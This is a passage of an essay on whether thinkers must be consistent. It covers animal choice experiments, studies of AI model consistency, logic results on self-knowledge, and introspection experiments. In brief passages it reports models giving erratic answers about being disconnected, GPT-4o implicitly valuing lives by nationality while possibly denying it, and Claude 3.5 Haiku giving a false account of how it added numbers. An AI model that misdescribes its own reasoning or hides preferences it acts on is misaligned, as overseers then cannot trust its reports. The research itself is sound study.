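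These replies make sense only from people who can see that claims conflict and want to remove the conflict when it threatens them. The contradiction also takes several steps to reach, since one has to trace the witch's ancestry back to the clan's founder and then down every other branch, so it is much more like the three conflicting beliefs about the date of a meeting than the belief that it is raining and not raining. The Azande would have been a better example of an alien logic if they had calmly said that one man both was and was not a witch, in the same sense.

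### Order without language

Researchers can study consistency in animals, which do not argue. In 2007 Logan Grosenick, Tricia Clement and Russell Fernald let male cichlid fish watch fights between rivals, arranged so that A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. Each watching fish then had a choice between B and D, which it had never seen together. B and D had each won one fight and lost one, so counting wins would not have helped. The fish spent more time near D, the weaker one, as they normally do when they can tell which rival is weaker. Psychologists call this transitive inference.

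Paper wasps can do something similar with colours. In 2019, Elizabeth Tibbetts and colleagues trained them on neighbouring pairs from a series of five colours, A to E, giving a mild electric shock for one colour in each pair. When the wasps were then offered the new pair of B and D, they chose B more often than chance would predict, although each of the two colours had brought a shock in one training pair and been safe in another. Honeybees had failed a comparable test.

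Neither result shows that an animal compares two claims and sees what follows. B appeared beside A, which never brought a shock, so B may have gained some of A's good associations. A simple learning rule of this kind can put five colours in order. In that case, at least one part of coherence, an ordering with no cycles, is simple enough for an insect brain to produce without words, reasons or anyone to persuade.

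Other organisms are less consistent. Thomas Waite offered grey jays one raisin a short way into a tube, two raisins farther in or three raisins farther still. The birds tended to prefer one raisin to two and two to three, but not one to three. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave slime moulds, which are brainless single cells that avoid light, foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit. The slime moulds' preferences formed an ordering without cycles, but their preference between two foods changed when Latty and Beekman added a third, inferior one. Decision theorists regard this as a fault because the inferior food gives no new information about the other two.

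Some of the inconsistency seen in animals' choices may come from the experiments. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues pointed out that an extra option can change how much an animal has eaten, and a hungry animal may reasonably choose differently from a full one. When they kept starlings equally hungry, the apparent irrationality disappeared.

### How selection can favour a cycle

In 2014 the biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston used a mathematical model to show that natural selection can favour choices that are circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) or that change when another option appears. An animal in their model gains food at the highest possible rate. Foods come and go, so those available now are a clue to what will be available soon.

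A simplified case shows how this works. A bird has two minutes left before dark and can see some of these foods:

| Food | Time to eat | Energy | If the bird leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | 2 minutes | 6 units | It stays |
| Berry | 1 minute | 7 units | It stays |
| Beetle | 1 minute | 5 units | It escapes |

Given the nut and the beetle, the bird should take the nut, because it has time for only one of them and the nut supplies 6 units to the beetle's 5. Given the berry and the nut, it should take the berry for the same reason. But given the beetle and the berry, it should take the beetle first, because the berry will still be there afterwards and the two together supply 12 units. So the bird picks the nut over the beetle, the beetle over the berry and the berry over the nut. It also switches from the nut to the beetle when the berry is added to those two options.

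A money pump would not work on this bird. If it held the berry and a trader offered the beetle in exchange, it would refuse, because it prefers the beetle only when it can have the berry too. Its choices form a cycle only if an observer records the first thing it eats instead of the whole meal. Among whole meals, it prefers 12 units to 7, 7 to 6 and 6 to 5. The example shows why McNamara and colleagues put "irrational" in quotation marks in their title. The bird is coherent about what matters to it, but an observer who did not know that beetles escape would probably miss this.

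Starlings sometimes make choices that lose them food. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between two options that might deliver food after a delay. One was less likely to deliver food but signalled whether it was coming. The birds could not use this information, yet they strongly preferred the option that gave it, as long as the signal came just after they chose. In the wild, a predator that learns early that its prey is escaping can give up the chase and save time, so the preference loses food only in a laboratory where giving up is impossible.

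Selection can also favour instability. *To maximize or randomize?* summarises a model by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo in which every member of a population faces the same risk at the same time. Suppose that creatures can nest in a valley or on a hill. In three years out of four, sunshine kills all the young on the hill, and in the fourth, floods kill all the young in the valley. A single creature's young are most likely to survive in the valley, but the first flood wipes out any family that always nests there. If each surviving nest yields three young, a family grows fastest when each member picks the valley with a probability of three quarters, and its numbers then multiply by about 1.7 a year in the long run. Identical creatures in identical situations therefore make different choices, and their descendants come to dominate the population.

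*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* therefore has good grounds to say that natural selection does not operate under principles of coherence. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. That often produces a consistent ranking, because a fish that misjudges its rivals gets hurt, but it can produce cyclical or random choices if those work better.

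### Noticing a clash

An animal with well-ordered preferences might still be unable to notice when two of its beliefs conflict. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested this with chimpanzees in 2025. Each chimpanzee received evidence that food was in one place, then evidence that it was somewhere else. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the later evidence was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. Further experiments suggested that they were weighing the two pieces of evidence against each other and not just following the latest clue. Giving up a belief when it conflicts with another therefore does not seem to require language, which counts against the view that the habit comes entirely from human argument.

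Even holding others to account has a distant parallel in paper wasps, whose facial markings indicate how strong a fighter each wasp is. When Tibbetts and Amanda Izzo painted weak wasps to look strong, other wasps attacked them more than they attacked wasps whose behaviour matched their faces. But the attackers were responding to a mismatch between a signal and current behaviour, and had no way to complain that a rival's signal today contradicted last week's.

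To make that complaint, or to notice a contradiction between beliefs several steps apart, a creature needs something like sentences, which people can remember, repeat and compare. A chimpanzee looking for food has to choose one place, so its conflicting beliefs about where the food is bear on the same decision. No decision forced the Azande to compare their beliefs about inheritance with their beliefs about clans until a visitor put the two together. The demand that *all* of a thinker's beliefs fit together, including those it never uses at the same time, may well come from argument. A creature that never argued could keep its beliefs consistent wherever a choice depended on several of them and leave its more distant contradictions alone, as most people do until somebody challenges them.

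## Whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thirty times without it remembering its earlier answers, which they cannot do with a person or an animal. They can also repeat this with models of very different ability. If minds must become consistent to succeed, more capable models should be more consistent. That result alone would not show that thought requires consistency, since the models could have learned it from the human writing they were trained on. But a very capable model that stayed inconsistent would be hard to explain for anyone who thinks capability requires consistency.

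The results depend on which kind of consistency researchers measure. Most studies measure stability or coherence, but the best-known one measures something narrower than either.

### Steady mistakes and erratic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kinds of mistakes capable models make. A model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way every time, while a model that is a "hot mess" should go wrong in different ways. To tell these apart, the researchers usually ran each model at least 30 times on each question and used a standard formula from statistics:

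error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its average answer is right, so all its error comes from scatter.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. In ten tries, an older model answers A twice and B eight times, while a newer model answers A nine times and B once. In one version of the formula, based on the Brier score, each answer is a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. The error is the squared distance between that list and the list for the right answer. A wrong answer's list differs by 1 in two places, so its error is 2.

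The older model is wrong in eight tries out of ten, so its average error is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Its average answer is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, while the right answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. Its squared bias is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, and the remaining 0.32 is variance. The second column shows the same calculation for the newer model.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in ten tries | 2 A, 8 B | 9 A, 1 B |
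| Squared bias | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Total error | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 90% |

The newer model makes an eighth as many mistakes, and both its bias and its variance are lower. But its error-incoherence is much higher, because bias fell further than variance. The newer model is also more stable. If each model gave two more answers at the same rates, the older model's two answers would differ 32% of the time and the newer model's 18%. So a rise in error-incoherence does not mean that a model has become less stable.

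### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice exams in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers note that they did the work in summer 2025, when these were leading models. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

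The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that models reasoned about for longer. The same was true of software repairs that took more steps. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every try when asked a question about being disconnected.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance still made up a much larger share of their error.

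The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on a general-knowledge exam at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks had less systematic error and less scatter in where they ended up, but the scatter shrank more slowly, so error-incoherence rose with size.

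Variance is fairly easy to reduce when a task can be repeated. Averaging several answers lowers it in proportion to the number of answers, but does not change the bias. This works in an exam, but not for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records.

### The survey behind the name

The phrase "hot mess" comes from a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis. Within every category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

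Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence, and the question about coherence combined how well a single fixed goal would explain an entity's behaviour with how far the entity avoided undermining itself. These can differ, since a university can pursue dozens of goals without undermining itself. People may also, like Frosini's limited observer, judge behaviour incoherent when they cannot follow the complicated set of aims behind it. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people judge intelligent things than of what those things are like.

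### What the measure leaves out

Critics of the paper object that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that answers B to every question gets a perfect score of 0. A model that makes one mistake in a million tries, with no pattern to its mistakes, gets a score close to 1, though most people would call it extremely consistent.

They also doubt that longer reasoning makes models erratic. Some questions may have a short plausible argument for only one answer but long plausible arguments for several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

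Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure describes what a model's mistakes are like, not how many it makes. He accepted that a broken model that always repeats itself is coherent by this definition. He argued that AI companies work hard to make models fail less often but do not train them to make the remaining failures steady or erratic. He considered the link between incoherence and task length extremely robust, and the link between incoherence and intelligence complex. The researchers also revised their summary of the paper to say that error-incoherence has an inconsistent relationship with intelligence.

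This answers the objection to the definition but limits what the study can show about consistency. A model could become more stable every year, as the newer model in the table did, while its error-incoherence kept rising. The study is evidence against the narrower claim that as models improve, their remaining mistakes will increasingly look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

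Humanity's First Exam measures stability more directly, and it tested models that were current in November 2026. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of four questions. The questions in each family need the same reasoning but differ in wording, objects or layout. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

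OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. Stronger models were generally more reliable, but some leading models failed a fifth or more of the families.

Kelly and colleagues report that each of the best five models solved every family when it needed only one success in four tries, so the failures do not come from a lack of ability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random among the questions, it would have passed about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. It passed many more than that, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few hard families.

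The exam may make models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the best models' scores. That figure doesn't measure how often people would get all sixteen answers right, but few people would be confident of doing so over 136 families. The exam also requires answers to be correct, not just stable, so a model that miscounted the same coffee mugs in the same way every time would fail.

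### Preferences in larger models

The strongest evidence that coherence increases with capability comes from a study of preferences, *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models ranged from small ones to the largest then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

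They then looked for cyclic preferences. Pairwise choices among three events can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. A single scale of value also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models', and larger models' preferences between gambles came closer to maximising expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

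Some of this coherence may come from the method. The models had to reply "A" or "B", so they could not say that they had no preference, as the musician choosing between an orchestra and a hospital might. The researchers also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always chose the first option would have contradicted itself whenever the order changed, but the combined answers would have made it look indifferent. The study's findings and those of Hägele and colleagues could both be true of the same model, because the study measured the coherence of a model's average choices, while Hägele and colleagues measured how far individual answers depart from the average.

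Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had increasingly similar preferences, and suspect that this comes from training on overlapping collections of text. The models' coherence could also come from that text. If people's writing mostly reflects preferences without cycles, a model that imitates the writing better will have fewer cycles too. The result therefore fits both the view that success requires coherence and the view that the models copied it from people.

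A model can have well-ordered preferences and still contradict them in what it says. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. Counting cycles in the model's preferences would not reveal such a conflict. It is closer to a failure of logical consistency, if a model's answers express beliefs at all.

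### Whether the preferences survive rewording

Later work has tested whether a model expresses the same preferences when researchers ask about them in different ways. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) finds that asking about moral choices in several phrasings reveals inconsistencies that don't appear with a single phrasing. *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews many studies in which models gave different answers to questions with the same meaning, and reports that remedies such as asking a model to reason step by step help only partly.

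Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' answers about money are consistent with each other. They gave six models a description of what a user wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Suppose a model says a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another. She should then be indifferent between them when the second is $100 cheaper. If the model compares the two flights directly and says the second would have to be $160 cheaper, no single set of values fits its answers.

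Conflicts of this kind were common in all six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Averaging 15 answers to each question did not remove them, so they were not just random variation. Even the best-fitting set of values missed the models' answers by an average of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

The comparison between models doesn't show a simple trend. The misfit for hotels was about 20% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 45% for Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model. But Claude Opus 4.8's two sets of answers clearly favoured opposite offers in 6 of 48 comparisons, whereas Qwen's did so only once. Qwen's answers may have been too noisy to establish more reversals.

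The preferences in this test belonged to an imagined user, so the models might have been poor at estimating them without having incoherent preferences of their own. People also put inconsistent prices on things when the question changes. Ford and colleagues suggest giving people the same test, which would show whether the models are worse than people.

Another test is whether a model's preferences affect what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offered models outcomes they had ranked highly if they did good work. None of the models reliably produced better work, though urging them to make an effort did improve it. A ranking that has no effect outside the questions used to find it is like the beliefs of Cherniak's woman below the dam, if she never acted on them. According to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), however, preferences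 inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

### Forecasts and chess positions

The other part of coherence is degrees of belief, which forecasting can test. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr looked for contradictions in systems whose answers people could not easily check. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would improve and then worsen, although a record can never get worse. A chess engine that plays better than any human sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, such as mirror images.

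The chess engine shows that a system can be extremely successful at a task without making fully consistent judgements. This is unsurprising if the inconsistencies are rare or rarely change its moves. An opponent also cannot exploit them by setting up a position and its mirror image in the same game, whereas a trader could profit from two different prices for the same bet.

Paleka and colleagues later built a larger test for forecasting models. It scored each model by how much a trader could be guaranteed to win by betting against its conflicting predictions, a strategy called a Dutch book. They found that models with more consistent predictions also tended to predict the outcomes more accurately. All the models in the study are now out of date.

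In forecasting, coherence does seem to accompany ability. Correct probabilities obey the rules of probability, so a forecaster whose probabilities are all close to correct cannot break those rules by much. Coherence may therefore improve as a by-product of accuracy, without any separate effort to avoid contradiction. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. For example, a forecaster in a desert who is certain every day that it will rain, and gives dry weather no chance, is coherent but almost always wrong.

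### Defining a concept and misusing it

More puzzlingly, a model can sometimes explain a concept but not use it. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues called this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise, write or edit examples of concepts they had just defined. On a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means guessing, their error rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them.

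In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

This need not be a contradiction between beliefs. A golfer can describe a good swing, make a bad one and see at once that it was bad. But people do not expect this gap between describing and doing with something as simple as a rhyme scheme. GPT-4o, like Stich's factory worker Otto, missed a step that most of us cannot imagine missing.

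Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test a person's understanding with a few good questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways. Someone who avoids all the usual mistakes has probably understood. If models make mistakes that no person would, a high mark is much weaker evidence that they understand. So at least one common standard for judging intelligence depends on how humans think. It assumes a link between explaining a concept and using it, which other kinds of systems may lack.

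### The model or the character

All these tests treat a model's answers as those of a single thinker, which ought to agree. But a language model can write in the voices of different characters, whose opinions will differ. Mazeika and colleagues used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages. If each simulated politician had coherent preferences, their disagreements with one another would not make the model inconsistent.

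In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues used a guessing game to illustrate how a model can play a consistent character without having settled which object that character has in mind. The model says it has thought of an object, and a player asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if someone returns to the same point in the game and asks again, the model may name a different object that also fits, so it need not have chosen one at the start.

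How researchers run a test partly determines whether it examines the model or the character. Hägele et al., Kelly et al. and Ford et al. all compared answers from separate runs, in which the model could not see its earlier answers. This tests how reliably a model gives the same answers, or produces the same character, each time it starts afresh. Asking several related questions in one conversation is a better test of the character, because the model can try to match its earlier answers, as a person taking a survey can.

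A philosopher who thinks that all thinkers must be largely consistent could use this distinction to defend that view. If the thinker is the character in a single conversation, conflicting answers from two conversations are a disagreement between two thinkers. But as with fragmentation, the defence needs an independent way to tell the characters apart, such as an instruction to play a lawyer or a poet. Claude Sonnet 4 switched its answer to exactly the same question about being disconnected, and the only reason to count two characters there would be to avoid admitting that one had been inconsistent.

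The argument from success depends on who bears the losses, not on how many characters there are. Suppose a company lets one model set prices in thousands of separate conversations. Each conversation could be coherent, yet a customer could buy cheaply in one and sell at a higher price in another. The company would lose money, just as it would if a single confused trader had set both prices.

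## Whether an intelligent system must know itself

None of the models in those tests had access to its other conversations, so none could detect contradictions between them. A thinker has to know something about its own beliefs to correct contradictions among them. Logicians have shown that no thinker short of omniscience can know everything about its own beliefs, and psychologists have found that people manage with much less of this knowledge than they think they have.

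### A truth that Maria cannot know

Suppose there are 212 books on Maria's shelf, and she has never counted them. Then this sentence is true: "There are 212 books on the shelf, and Maria doesn't know that there are." Anyone else could come to know this, but Maria can't:

1. Suppose Maria knows the whole sentence.
2. Then she knows its first half, so she knows that there are 212 books.
3. She also knows its second half. Nobody can know something false, so the second half is true, and she doesn't know that there are 212 books.
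4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so she cannot know the whole sentence.

If Maria counts the books, she makes the second half false, so the whole statement is no longer true. The same argument works for anything she doesn't know. In symbols, K(p ∧ ¬Kp) is impossible, where K means "Maria knows that".

The logician Frederic Fitch published this argument in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces it to a report that Alonzo Church wrote as an anonymous referee in 1945. Philosophers usually apply it to everyone at once, and it then implies that if every truth is knowable, there are no truths that nobody ever knows, which is hard to believe. Some defenders of knowability reply by revising logic, but intuitionists, for example, accept the four lines above and object only to a later step.

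Maria's ignorance about the shelf is harmless, but the same argument applies to facts about Maria herself, such as her blood pressure. If she doesn't know her blood pressure, there is a second truth she cannot know while her ignorance lasts, namely that she has that blood pressure and doesn't know it. Her doctor could know both truths, so a mind can be more knowable to others than to itself.

### A reasoner that cannot prove its own consistency

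A thinker with such gaps may also be unable to prove that its own beliefs are consistent. In his second incompleteness theorem of 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms.

*Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?* (Krajewski, 1988) describes how Gödel gave each symbol of a formal system a number, which turned sentences about proofs into sentences about numbers. He could then write a sentence, G, that amounts to "the system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore never proves G.

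The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if the system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could then prove G. Since a consistent system can't prove G, it can't prove its own consistency either.

An inconsistent system can prove anything by the rule of explosion, including its own consistency. So among formal reasoners of this kind, only an inconsistent one can find a proof that it is consistent. Consistency therefore does not guarantee self-access, and here it prevents one form of it.

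An outsider with stronger axioms may be able to prove the system consistent, but then has to take those axioms on trust. Krajewski calls this an act of faith, though he sees little danger of mathematics collapsing. Such trust is sometimes misplaced. Frege thought the axioms of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* were laws of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

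The theorem limits what a system can prove, but the system can still reasonably believe that it is consistent. A logical inductor, for example, becomes almost certain that nobody will find a contradiction in its axioms within any given number of steps that it can compute. But Frege was also confident in his axioms, which turned out to be inconsistent, and a thinker that relies on evidence has to accept that it may be wrong.

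### Whether minds exceed machines

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's work to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument. Suppose someone claims that a machine can prove exactly what Lucas can. The machine has its own sentence G, which it cannot prove if it is consistent. Lucas can see that G is true, because G states only that the machine can't prove it. So Lucas can do something the machine can't, and he can use the same argument against any other machine.

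But Lucas has shown only that G is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, he has to know that the machine is consistent. If the machine matches him, he would then have to know that his own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Frege did not know this about his. Krajewski concludes that the argument begs the question and even implies that Lucas is inconsistent.

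In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody would infer that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. Like Maria, he is just in the wrong position to assert one truth.

Turing answered this sort of argument years before Lucas made it, in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* to the London Mathematical Society. Its best-known line, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, is that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Turing thought Gödel's theorem and others like it came close to proving this, but that they placed no limit on a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Mathematicians make mistakes too, so he asked that machines be given the same allowance.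 Minsky later objected similarly that enforcing consistency limits a system.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that a weaker claim could be saved from Lucas's argument, namely that Lucas may be a machine, but if he is, he cannot know which one. A robot mathematician given a printout of its own program could read every line, but it couldn't know with mathematical certainty that the program produces exactly the truths it knows. If it knew that, it would know that the program was consistent and could then know G, which the program does not produce.

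The logician William Reinhardt conjectured that a knower can say "I am a machine, but I cannot know which" without contradiction, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. His proof concerns an ideal knower of arithmetic, whose knowledge is all true and includes everything that follows from it. This knower can consistently know that whatever it knows is true and that some program generates all its knowledge, but it can't know of any particular program that that program is the right one.

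Carlson's proof shows that a perfectly consistent mind could be a machine and know that it is one, yet be unable to identify its own program. No real thinker is like Carlson's knower, however, and the proof leaves open whether people are machines.

### A question that only the users can answer

A recent theorem turns the same blind spot into a problem for the users of AI systems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define strictly:

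- An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may say "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A human-level reasoner has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

One problem Panigrahy and Sharan consider is whether a computer program stops on every input. They describe a program, D, whose input consists of a program P and a record that supposedly shows the AI system, A, examining P. If the record is not a genuine run of A, or does not end with the verdict that P always stops, D stops at once. Otherwise, D runs P on the same input D received and then gives a different output from P's.

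If A is accurate, D always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P always stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that D always stops, but A can never report this. If it did, someone could give D the genuine record of that verdict together with D's own text. D would then have to run itself on the same input and produce an output different from its own, which is impossible. An accurate system must therefore answer "don't know" to a question that users who trust it can answer.

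The users have an advantage over A only because they trust it. Suppose A also assumed that it was accurate, followed their argument and announced that D always stops. Given the record of that announcement, D would restart itself forever, and A would be wrong. So even an accurate system cannot safely act on the assumption that it is accurate.

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate and trusted system might solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they do not claim, as Lucas did, that people can outdo every machine. If a system's engineers teach it the answer for D, they create a new system with its own version of D. The definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding, since a system fails it by missing one problem that someone has built out of its own code. The users' proof relies on their trust in A, so if A has ever made a mistake, they may have proved something false.

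### How people explain their own choices

People can get through the day without proving that they are consistent, but they value more ordinary self-knowledge, such as a driver's knowledge that she braked because the light was red. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often mistaken even about such everyday reasons. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

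Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their own behaviour with the same general theories they would apply to a stranger. Someone choosing stockings might say they liked the knit, rather than that the pair was on the right, because the knit seems a sensible reason for the choice. In support, they showed that outsiders who only read about an experiment tended to guess the same causes that participants gave for their own behaviour.

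In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that were only in the photograph they had rejected.

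These people did know some things about their own minds. The shoppers, for example, knew that they were choosing stockings and which pair they preferred. But they had no access to the causes of the preference, so they explained it by interpreting themselves charitably. Some of the consistency that people find in their own thinking may therefore come from their explanations, just as some of the consistency a linguist finds in a stranger's thinking may come from the translation.

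### Adding 36 and 59

A language model can misdescribe its own methods in much the same way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the two together gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the columns and carrying the 1.

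According to Anthropic, the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It learned to explain them from people's writing, but had to develop its own way of adding. The false explanation did not affect the sum, so a system can calculate well without knowing how it does so. A system's own account is also not a reliable test of whether people understand it.

The same researchers found a kind of self-access that does affect the answers. By default, the network tended to respond that it lacked enough information. Questions about a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, triggered other activity that suppressed this response, and the model answered. It did not name a sport for the invented Michael Batkin, but when the researchers artificially switched on the signal for a known answer, it responded quite consistently that he plays chess.

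This signal is useful but crude. A familiar name can trigger it even if the model knows nothing else about the person, and the model then makes something up. People rely on similar shortcuts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that what seems like insight into one's own memory can come from a mere feeling of familiarity.

### Noticing an injected thought

A system can describe itself correctly without special access to its own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example of such access, because people can detect it in themselves without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this access privileged because nobody else can find out in the same way. The evidence that language models have it is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model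 trained on records of that behaviour. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models are no better at guessing their own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly they choose words, than at guessing another model's. They may only be judging how random the text looks.

Experimenters can test self-reports more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) reports such experiments from 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to identify the injected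 thought, and it had to report noticing one before it wrote the word, since it could otherwise have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, did best but still usually failed. For example, when Lindsey injected "ocean", it replied that it noticed no thought and that the ocean remained calm.

Later researchers tried similar tests on models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that a model detected far more injections after researchers removed its tendency to refuse requests, perhaps because training had taught it to deny having thoughts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, improved a model's performance by first showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model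 introspection*, altered models' internal activity at one of ten places in a text, or at none, and asked the models which place it was, if any.

| Study | Task | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Notice and identify a concept | About 20% | None in 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Notice a concept | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same study | The same, with refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
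| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Detect an earlier injection | 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | 0.6 points higher with the document |
| Zou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Find the altered place | 44% | 37% |
| Zou and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Find the altered place | 54% | 11% |
| Zou and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | Find the altered place | 66% | 12% |

The success rates are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. A success rate also means little without the rate of false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* included tests of a model before the training that turns it into an assistant. That model reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its correct reports were not evidence that it had detected the injections.

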